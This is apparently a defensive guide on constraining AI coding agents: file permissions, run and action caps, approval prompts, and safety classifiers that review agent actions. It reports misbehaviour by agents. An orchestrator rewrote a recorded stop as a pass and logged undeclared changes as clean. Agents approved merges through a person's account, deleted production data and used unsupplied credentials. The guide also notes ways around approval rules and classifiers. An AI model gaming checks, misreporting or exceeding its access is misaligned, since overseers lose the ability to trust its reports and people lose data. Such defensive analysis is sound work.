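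Zup's failed block on file deletion showed that such rules have to cover every tool that can produce the same effect. A list of forbidden commands has a similar weakness, since a short script can often do what a forbidden command does. A list of permitted commands is stricter, but it interrupts the agent more often, and a permitted program such as a test runner can still execute whatever code the agent has written. Operating system file permissions avoid the problem because they apply no matter which program tries to change the file. For valuable files, they should be the main protection, with command lists as a supplement.

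### Keep the agent on its own branch

The agent can work on its branch inside the developer's folder, where the developer sees each edit immediately, or in a separate copy of the project. A separate copy takes more disk space and some setup, but every edit in it is the agent's, and the developer can discard the work from a bad session by deleting the folder.

The rule that protects the main branch should be set on the server that holds the shared code, where the agent cannot change it. The person who approves a merge should not be the author of the change. Copilot's cloud agent has this separation built in. If an agent runs under the developer's own account, the server cannot distinguish the agent's changes from the developer's.

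The agent needs its own account on the code server, with no right to approve anything. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite Manji's *Who Approved This?*, a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup. After the startup began to require approval from someone other than the author, 71 of the 263 merges that followed rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Those merges, more than a quarter of the total, satisfied the rule without any evidence that a second person had looked at the code.

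### Declare which files may change

An agent working in its own branch can still edit parts of the project unrelated to its task. AWS warns that an agent asked to fix a bug may also restructure the surrounding code or disable an unreliable test. These extra changes can introduce new bugs and make the review harder. The team can prevent many of them by listing in advance which files may change and rejecting edits to any others.

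Mandl and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent adds a check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. Before the work starts, the team sets seven conditions. These include keeping all changes inside the payments folder, leaving the service's public interface unchanged, and adding no package from outside an approved list. One run produces code that may well work but fails because it uses an unapproved package. Two other runs solve the task with different code, and both pass. A short script can test most of the conditions.

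A team can enforce the list in the sandbox or at the merge. A sandbox blocks any write outside the list before it happens, but the agent gets stuck if the developer forgot to list a file it needs, which is common in large projects. At the merge, a script compares the names of the changed files with the list. This works with any agent and leaves it free to explore, but some of its work is wasted, and the script misses anything the agent changed outside the project. A team can reasonably combine the two by using the sandbox to confine writes to the workspace and applying the narrower list at the merge.

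Abdo and Brom's own study relied on an agent to enforce the list of permitted files. They examined nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including Python programs, a numerical solver and several books. An orchestrator agent gave each executor agent one task and a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. If it found a change that no task had declared, it was supposed to stop.

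The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks:

| Origin of the undeclared change | Flagged checks |
|---|---|
| A program that synchronises files with cloud storage | 6 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the researchers' own request | 3 |
| A test command that rebuilt files missing from the list | 1 |
| An executor that ran an extra check and left temporary files | 1 |

The executors largely kept to their lists, but the study had no comparison group without lists, so it doesn't show that the lists restrained them. The orchestrator was less reliable, stopping the work because of the check in only four of the 11 cases. In one case it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite the result as a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the record of the stop survived, but the work continued a few minutes later. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes that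 the orchestrator had recorded as clean, so the true number of cases is higher than 11.

The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software compare the files and stop the work when the check fails, so that the agent cannot change the result. Abdo and Brom suggest this but did not test it. In their results, more than half of the alarms came from the synchronisation program, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Using a separate copy of the project, which no other program or person writes to, would remove most of these false alarms. Comparing contents instead of modification times would also help, since in one case the program had only set back the dates of two files.

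The researchers' own requests are harder to handle because they asked for extra changes in the middle of a round, and the workflow had no way to add them to the list. A strict check needs a quick way to amend the list, with a person's approval, or users will work around it.

### Protect tests, build configuration and settings

Some files need protection even inside the permitted folder, because they determine whether the other limits work. An agent told to make a failing test pass can repair the code or weaken the test. Mandl and colleagues therefore deny the agent write access to the acceptance tests, the automated build configuration and the list of approved packages, and their merge check confirms that nobody has altered the tests for the task. Protecting the build configuration also matters because build servers often hold deployment credentials, so an edited build can run with more access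 than the agent has.

A complete ban on editing tests is simple to enforce but blocks legitimate work. Once the checkout page has a discount field, an existing test that expects the old layout may be wrong. The team could let the agent add new test files but have a person review any edit to an existing one. This keeps most of the ban's protection, because new tests can't weaken existing ones as long as the agent can't change which tests run.

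The agent's own settings need protection for a similar reason. They can include its permissions, its standing instructions and the outside tools it may call, so one bad edit affects every later session. AWS advises teams to review the file that connects tools to the agent as carefully as access rights. It also warns against a setting that approves every tool call automatically. Administrators can go further and store the permissions where the agent cannot write to them.

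Somebody else's project can also contain settings for the agent. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed the order after receiving reports of vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini CLI ignores a project's configuration until the user has marked the folder as trusted. Developers should also check an unfamiliar project's settings before starting an agent in it.

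Few projects seem to write such limits down. Abdo and Brom cite Madatha's *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, which searched 10,008 code repositories and found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries, a result Madatha treats as indicative. Some teams may set their limits elsewhere, such as in a company-wide policy, but someone who takes over a project can't assume that limits exist.

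### Limit the form of the edits

A team can also restrict how the agent edits files. When a language model rewrites a whole file, it sometimes cuts the file short or alters passages it was supposed to copy. CodeGen's editing tool therefore accepts only targeted replacements. The model supplies the file name, the exact text to find and the replacement text, and the rest of the file stays unchanged.

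Having an agent replace specific lines instead of rewriting whole files reduces accidental changes. Suppose a task requires changing three lines in a 2,000-line file, and the model miscopies one line in 100,000. If it rewrites the whole file, it has to copy 1,997 lines correctly, and the chance of at least one accidental change is 1 − 0.99999^1,997, or about 2%. A targeted replacement avoids nearly all of this copying. At 100 such tasks a day, whole-file rewrites would cause about two accidental changes a day. Reviewers could easily miss these changes, which may be far from the lines they expect to read.

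CodeGen also tells the model to read a file before editing it, so that it doesn't edit from an outdated or invented version, but this rule appears only in its prompt. A developer could enforce it by making the editing tool refuse any file that the model has not read in its current state. Pinto and colleagues report that better tools, with clearer descriptions and error messages, improved reliability more consistently than changes to the prompt. They give no measurements, but their experience is consistent with Do and colleagues' benchmark, in which narrow tools reduced misbehaviour and written rules alone barely did.

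Targeted replacement prevents accidental damage to the surrounding code, but the new lines can still be wrong. Moonwell's bug, a missing multiplication, would have fit in a very small edit.

For errors of that kind, the team has to say what the code should do. AWS recommends writing a specification of what must change and what must not, and having a person review it before the agent starts. For a bug fix, it should list the behaviour that has to keep working. The specification for the discount field might require orders without a discount to keep the same total, the page to keep accepting every current payment method and the payment code to stay untouched. Reviewers can then compare the change with the specification. Writing one takes time, so it makes more sense for a checkout page than for an internal chart.

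A specification alone is just more text in the prompt, with the weaknesses of any written rule. To enforce it, the team has to turn its statements into checks. For example, a test can compare the totals of orders without a discount before and after the change, and the list of permitted files can exclude the payment code. Mandl and colleagues do the same with the payment service's public interface, which software can compare automatically.

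The checks test only what somebody thought to specify. In the bank account example, the requirement does not cover account numbers in lower-case letters, so a version of the code that accepts them and a version that refuses them could both meet all seven conditions.

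## Cap how much the agent can do and how fast

An agent that uses only its permitted files and credentials can still cause damage by repeating a permitted action too many times. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. The team had set no budget or stopping condition. A coding agent that keeps retrying a failing test can run up costs in the same way.

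Software can cap a single run of the agent, a single action within a run, or the whole team's flow of changes. What should happen at the cap depends on which of these it limits:

| Cap on | What it counts | Sensible response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Steps, tokens, money, time, retries | Warn at about 80%, then stop and save the work |
| One action | Files deleted, lines changed, database rows affected | Hold the action and ask a person |
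| The team | Open changes, merges per hour, agents working at once | Delay new work, but let current work finish |

Software has to hold a large deletion before it happens, because it may be impossible to undo. A run that has used up its budget only needs to end. One more open change than the limit allows does no harm by itself and can wait.

### End runs that go on too long

A cap on a run is reliable only if the harness enforces it. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, in a loop. In one version, a harness called CodeScribe counted the calls to the model and ended each phase at the limit, and no phase overran. The other version ran in Claude Code, with the limit stated only in the prompt.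 The writing agent often exceeded that limit, and in one phase it made 67 calls against a limit of 30.

CodeScribe's perfect record was almost guaranteed, because the software doesn't allow further calls. The prompt's frequent failures are more informative, although they come from only three runs. The hard limit didn't noticeably reduce output. With the same model, Opus 5, CodeScribe completed 12 to 15 files per run and the loop in Claude Code completed 13 to 15.

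A tighter cap cuts off more work. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The pair attempted each problem once with a limit of 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text in which model providers measure use) and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Under the tighter limits, the pair used 90% fewer tokens (3,461 on average instead of 34,606) and solved 37 problems (52.9%) instead of 42 (60.0%). The difference in problems solved is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

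The token cap probably didn't contribute to the saving, because the capped attempts varied so little in length that none can have come near 50,000 tokens. The more likely causes are the limit of three rounds and the prompts, which repeatedly included how much of their budget the agents had used.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling an agent about its token cap helps, separately from the effect of enforcing the cap. The agents repaired short Python programs in 5,835 runs. The researchers varied whether the harness enforced a cap and whether the prompt mentioned it. Because any extra sentence can change a model's behaviour, they also tested a placebo, a neutral sentence of the same length that described the task as part of a batch of evaluations. The table gives the results for the main set of 136 tasks, with four runs per task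 in each condition.

| Enforced cap | Extra sentence in the prompt | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Under the enforced cap, the sentence about the budget did no better than the neutral one. A running countdown of the remaining tokens made no difference either. Enforcing the cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth.

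The cap saved about 946,000 tokens per hundred runs, which is less than $10 at $10 per million tokens, but a developer would have to fix 20 more bugs by hand. It left room for only about two attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate rose from 63.0% with room for one attempt to 82.4% with room for four. The models were also fairly small open ones working on single functions, so the exact figures may not carry over to a stronger agent in a large project. Still, a run cap should normally sit well above what a task ordinarily uses. A cap at that level can end an eleven-day loop without interrupting work that is going well.

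Spending caps are only approximate, because the harness gets the token count for a reply only when the reply is complete. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Limiting the length of each reply keeps such overruns small.

The run cap also has to cover any agents that the first one starts. If every agent may start three more, the fifth generation alone has 243. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents automatically on a repository. By default, a run can assign work to only one further agent, and the agent's own work ends after 20 minutes, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*. Claude Code's workflows are much more permissive. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives their limits as 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in total per run. The total limit would stop agents from starting others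 endlessly, but the bill could still be large.

A run that hits its cap may stop halfway. On a branch this is mostly a nuisance, because the developer can discard the edits or continue from them. It is more serious if the agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new table. The harness should therefore stop the agent between steps, and the database should apply steps that belong together either completely or not at all.

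The harness should also save a record of unfinished work. CodeScribe tells the agent to report what is blocking it after several failures in a row, and it passes a list of unfinished items to the next cycle. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, sets a similar goal for the open-source agent OpenDev, which should keep working gracefully as its tokens or steps run out. A warning at 80%, Ye and Tan's example, leaves some budget for recording what is unfinished. The warning may not help the agent solve more tasks, but it gives the harness and the developer time to prepare for the stop.

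### Limit the size of a single action

Caps on single actions mainly reduce irreversible losses. Suppose an agent has to delete 12 expired test accounts, but its query matches 40,000 customers. Software between the agent and the database can run the deletion as a transaction, a set of operations that takes effect only after a final confirmation. The software counts the affected rows, and if there are more than 100, it withholds the confirmation and shows the count to a person, who decides whether to go ahead.

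A cap on deletions should account for how much data each one destroys. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume with a single request, so a cap that allowed even one deletion would not have stopped it. The agent's cap should be zero for operations that remove a whole database or volume.

Slowing the agent down can be enough to limit damage that builds up one action at a time. If the harness had allowed only one deletion a second, the agent that reportedly deleted 466 files a second would have deleted about ten before a developer could react. Builds routinely create and remove thousands of temporary files, so the folders for those files would need an exemption.

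Finished changes also need a size cap, because nobody can properly review an enormous one. By default, a run in GitHub Agentic Workflows can open one pull request, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of edits, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. If the changes exceed the file limit, the system refuses to create the pull request and reports the file count and the setting to change. A team that regularly regenerates 250 documentation files can raise the limit to 300. An agent can't easily raise it, because the system by default rejects the agent's edits to configuration folders.

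A cap on the size of each change gives people and agents a reason to split a large task into pieces that fit under it. If the cap is 500 lines and the task takes 1,500, three changes can each pass without any reviewer seeing the whole task. The first change might also go live without a safety check that only the third adds. Counting lines per task instead of per change would expose such splits.

Splitting is often right, however, if the pieces follow the structure of the work. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) divides projects into tasks of one to four hours, each with a single deliverable and a list of the tasks that must finish before it. Agents work in parallel on tasks that don't depend on each other. In simulations with no limit on the number of agents, this was up to 14.3 times as fast as doing the tasks one by one. When only two agents could run at once, it was 1.4 times as fast.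 A tight cap on simultaneous agents therefore loses most of the speedup, which may be acceptable if reviewers couldn't keep up anyway.

### Match open changes to review capacity

Limiting the number of changes an agent can make limits how many faulty ones accumulate before somebody notices, though it doesn't make any single change safer. Suppose an error in the agent's standing instructions puts the same flaw into every change at the invented company, and two days pass before anyone sees it. The company has 200 changes to repair if the agent makes 100 a day, but only 40 if it makes 20 a day. It could also have only 40 to repair at 100 a day if it noticed the flaw within ten hours, so better monitoring can reduce the repairs just as much without the loss of output.

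The benefit also depends on how people find the flaw. If it appears in a weekly report, a lower rate helps because the company makes fewer changes before the report arrives. But if reviewers have a one-in-fifty chance of spotting it in each change they read, they will need about 50 changes on average. A lower rate then only postpones the discovery, because those 50 changes take two and a half days to arrive instead of half a day.

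Review capacity is a better reason for a team cap. Suppose the company gets 100 changes a day, but its reviewers can properly check only 60. If they refuse to skim, the backlog grows by 40 a day. After ten working days, 400 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven days for review. By then other people have altered the shared code, and some of the waiting changes no longer fit it.

Now suppose the company allows at most 30 open changes. The average number of items in a stable queue equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average time each one spends there (Little's law). With 30 open changes and 60 reviews a day, the average wait is 30/60, or half a day.

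The cap doesn't add review capacity. The other 40 changes a day stay on the list of unstarted tasks. But an unstarted task uses no tokens and can't conflict with other code, and the company can choose the 60 changes that matter most. In the formula, λ falls from 100 to 60 and the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $12,000 a day, entirely because the company is making fewer changes.

Bots that update a project's outside packages used such caps long before coding agents existed. According to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*, Dependabot stops proposing ordinary version updates when five are open, until someone merges or closes one. Renovate's *Configuration options* lists default limits of ten open pull requests at once and two new ones per hour. The hourly limit is partly meant to reduce the load on test servers. After each merge, Renovate updates the remaining branches to match the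 new shared code, and their tests run again. Merging ten open changes one at a time can cause 45 extra test runs, and merging 40 can cause 780.

Both bots exempt security updates from their caps on open pull requests. A company that caps its agents needs a similar exemption for urgent repairs. Otherwise the fix for an outage could wait behind 30 routine changes, much as Moonwell's correction had to wait for a vote.

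In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests each outside contributor can have open. Pull requests opened by a contributor's agent count towards that person's total. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that GitHub added the limit because developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while a review still takes a person about as long as before.

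This feature won't help most companies with their own agents. According to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*, it covers public repositories and people without write access, whereas a company's developers usually have write access to private repositories. The company would need its own script, which could refuse to start another agent task while 30 changes are open. The script should count changes across all repositories, because a limit of ten in each of 20 repositories would allow 200 open changes at once, and all of them could have the same flaw.

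Dhruv and colleagues tied their team cap to human approval. Their agents translated files in groups of about five. A script blocked new groups while three finished ones were waiting for approval, or while any waiting group contained a file that had failed its checks. The agents could still finish a group they had already opened, so no work was cut off halfway. These rules kept the unapproved work to roughly 15 or 20 files.

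### Choose the numbers from records

People often choose these limits by intuition. When the developers of GRASS, an open-source mapping program, discussed GitHub's new setting for limiting each user's open pull requests, Karlovská (2026) proposed "two or three" in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. The setting accepts any number from 1 to 1,000. A poor guess does little harm in this case, because the maintainers can change the limit the next day and contributors lose only some time.

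A run cap set slightly too low can waste a lot of good work. *AgentDRC* (2026) measures this effect for an agent that corrects design-rule violations in chip layouts. With a limit of four passes, the agent solved 25.2% of tasks on its first attempt, often because it ran out of passes partway through a repair. It solved 30.4% with either six or ten passes, but ten cost more than twice as much as four. The agent rarely recovered after starting a task in the wrong direction, however many passes it had. The researchers chose a limit of six.

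Even carefully calibrated caps can be too low. Nabi and colleagues had to replace their first rule for setting caps because it left seven of 11 trial tasks without enough tokens for a single call to the model. They also cite a finding that the same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, so a cap near the average would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed.

A team can avoid most of this by starting with a generous run cap and recording how many steps its successful runs take. If 99% of successful runs at the invented company finish within 150 steps, a cap of 150 would interrupt about one good run a day. GitHub recommends starting with conservative limits and raising them as needed. That advice suits caps on single actions better than caps on whole runs, because an unnecessary question about a deletion takes only a minute to answer.

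The team should measure again whenever it changes models. In CodeScribe, Opus 5 needed 25 to 30 tool calls for each file it completed, while Sonnet 5 needed 130 to 148. A cap set at twice Opus 5's normal use would have stopped Sonnet 5 less than halfway through a typical file.

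## Decide which actions need approval while the agent works

Some tasks require actions that could do serious harm, so narrow permissions and caps can't block all of them. The harness can pause before such an action and show it to a person, who allows or refuses it. Wang and colleagues found these approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed. People judge prompts badly when they get a lot of them, so a team has to decide which actions need one.

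### Sort actions by reversibility and reach

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. The harness first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then runs any remaining action on a permitted list without asking, and sends the rest to a person. The order matters when the lists overlap. If a developer has permitted every git command but the company has forbidden one of them, the harness must refuse that command.

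Two questions help to place an action on a list: whether anyone could undo it, and how far the damage would reach if it were wrong. The invented company might sort ten common actions like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach if it is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | Nothing changes | None, unless the file holds secrets | Allow |
| Edit a source file on the agent's branch | Yes, with git | One branch | Allow |
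| Run the tests against a temporary database | Yes | The temporary database | Allow |
| Install a package from the approved list | Yes | One developer's machine | Allow |
| Discard edits that nobody has saved in git | No | One developer's recent work | Ask |
| Send a message to a colleague or customer | No | The recipients | Ask |
| Delete a remote branch (one on the shared server) | Only if somebody has a copy | Everyone working on that branch | Ask |
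| Change the structure of the production database | Often not | All users | Ask |
| Use a credential that the task did not supply | Depends on the credential | Everything the credential opens | Refuse |
| Delete a production database or its backups | No | All users | Refuse |

Which actions need approval depends on how the company has set up its systems. The company can let the agent run tests without approval only because its tests have their own database. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, running the tests wiped live records.

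Remote branch deletion shows why some actions belong in the middle group. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Forbidding such deletions would block legitimate cleanup, but an approval prompt listing the branches would have let the user correct any misunderstanding in a few seconds.

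A short list of broad categories will block some safe actions. A long list of narrow ones avoids this, but Huang and Zhou point out that someone has to maintain it. Rules can also miss an action if the agent phrases it differently. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule requiring approval for commands that start with `git push` misses the same push when an option comes between `git` and `push`. For anything on the "refuse" list, the company using the agent should also withhold the necessary credential, so that the action fails even if the rule misses it.

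A vendor's default rules can change too. In March 2026, Claude Code's automated check blocked direct pushes to the main branch. By November, Anthropic listed these pushes among the actions it allows by default, leaving the code server's branch protection to stop them. A company that had relied on the old default could have lost that check without changing its settings.

When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer its approval requests. The safe choice is to deny any action that would require asking, and Claude Code has a mode that does this. The agent can then finish whatever doesn't need approval and leave the rest for the morning.

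### Why asking about everything fails

The simplest policy is to ask for approval of every command and edit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they approved 97% by August.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, but it does make reading feel pointless. Suppose each change at the invented company triggers 40 prompts, or 4,000 a day in total. With q at 0.0001, one change in 10,000 causes an irreversible loss, so one prompt in 400,000 is catastrophic. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see one about every 16 years. Less serious mistakes are more common, but few people would stay alert for something so rare.

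Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, telling developers about past incidents seems unlikely to fix the problem.

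Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that exempted some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules exempted every command that starts Python, which is close to exempting everything because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

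*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, usually to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't judge it without opening the script.

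*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that users may repeatedly approve actions because of fatigue or a deadline rather than trust. A tool that learns preferences from those approvals would therefore learn to permit actions that nobody had considered.

### What people and a classifier catch

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people notice a dangerous approval prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the experiment, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The researchers also ran the same commands through the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model that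 judges each proposed action in place of the user.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If either could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 between them, or 89.6%. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have improved on the classifier by about half a percentage point.

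Some of the gap probably comes from the setting. Anthropic sells the classifier and was about to make it the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers did not own the code and had nothing to lose, whereas an engineer might well be more careful with a command against their own database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to catch, and Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. However, lack of ownership doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

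Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for how much harm each one involved and whether the user had asked for it. Its safety monitoring had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. In sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

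This comparison covers real work, but nobody assigned the sessions to the two modes at random. Anthropic tells people to review actions by hand when they work on important infrastructure. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where serious harm is possible, and the rate will be higher even if the reviewers are good. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so a company can't use them to estimate q.

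The experiment's figures allow a rough calculation, though. If each of the invented company's 4,000 daily prompts takes ten seconds, they use about 11 hours of developers' time a day, which costs $667 at $60 an hour. Before the company narrowed its credentials, irreversible losses averaged $10,000 a day, so inattentive developers who caught 13.6% of them would have saved $1,360 a day, about twice what the prompts cost. Afterwards, those losses averaged $2,000 a day, and the same developers would save $272, less than half of what the prompts cost, while a classifier that caught 89% would save $1,780. Prompting for everything can therefore pay for itself where an agent has far too much access, but narrowing the access is a better remedy.

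### Ask rarely, and about the plan

Users reject only 3% of single actions but 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. In plan mode, the agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes down what it intends to do. It normally edits nothing until the developer approves. The two rates measure different things, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Still, the 39% rate suggests that people read plans and feel free to object to them.

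Plans also deal with the problems that bother developers most. When Wu and colleagues asked why people step in while an agent is working, the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent has edited anything, but would struggle to find it in a series of approval prompts that each make sense alone.

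At two minutes per plan, the invented company would spend a little over three hours a day on its 100 changes, compared with 11 hours for the individual prompts. It could save more by skipping plans for trivial edits.

However, a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. At PocketOS, a plan to work on the staging environment would have looked harmless, because the agent searched for another token only after it ran into the credentials problem. The approval should name the systems and data the agent may change, and the harness should request approval again before any sensitive action outside them. Developers seem to want such checks. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

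Reducing the number of approval prompts is not enough to make people judge them well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task; in one, the assistant read bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to approve or block each action, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their block rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

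This happened because people put off the decision and then gave in. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two out of three unrequested actions that came up under those rules. The tasks were everyday errands, not coding sessions, and developers may be stricter when a database is at stake. Still, the result favours putting an action on the "refuse" list whenever the team already knows it should not be allowed, because people in the middle of a task will often find a reason to say yes.

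The remaining approval prompts should describe the effect of the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover from it. A developer can judge "Delete 14 branches on the shared server, three of which contain work that exists nowhere else" more easily than the raw command, which they would have to interpret first. Software can often work out these details before showing the prompt.

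### Let a classifier check the rest

Apart from the steps in the plan and the few actions that need a person's approval, an agent runs many commands that no list covers. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send these commands to a second model.

Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which allow an action, refuse it or require the user's approval. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows all Python commands. Apart from some protected files, it then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without further checks, because version control can undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

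The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real overeager actions that staff had refused or that reviewers had flagged afterwards:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
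|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If the invented company's 4,000 daily actions were similar, the quick filter alone would wrongly block 340 of them and the full process 16. The full process would interrupt work far less often but let through more dangerous actions. How many more is uncertain because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

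The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the outputs so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it. The classifier therefore sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a query or invented it.

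In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier recognised the danger but took a vague remark as permission. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (pull request) had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its rules now require the user to name the exact action, but a model still has to interpret them. Developers can help by specifying what they want deleted or overwritten, and by putting absolute prohibitions in a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs. Administrators should set such rules centrally, since a developer's own exceptions can override the company's softer instructions to the classifier.

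When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This keeps an agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through. Unattended runs lack this protection. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but now it only refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A team that runs agents overnight therefore needs its own cap on refused actions.

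Codex relies more on its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex ran 9,280 of them within the sandbox, with no review. The other 720 needed to cross the sandbox's boundary, and a reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

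Codex's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions, and auto mode blocked 83% of real ones, but the two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which product is safer. Codex's reviewer has more context than auto mode because it receives the outputs of commands and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up for itself. The extra text could also mislead it, and OpenAI's testers did find ways to trick it into approving commands. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't protect anything valuable that the team has left inside.

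According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. This is a good model for approvals in general because a permission that covers a single action can't gradually widen the agent's access. OpenAI also recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, and warns against teaching the reviewer to approve them without checking them closely.

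An independent test of auto mode produced a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but leave open which systems the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the ones it should have stopped.

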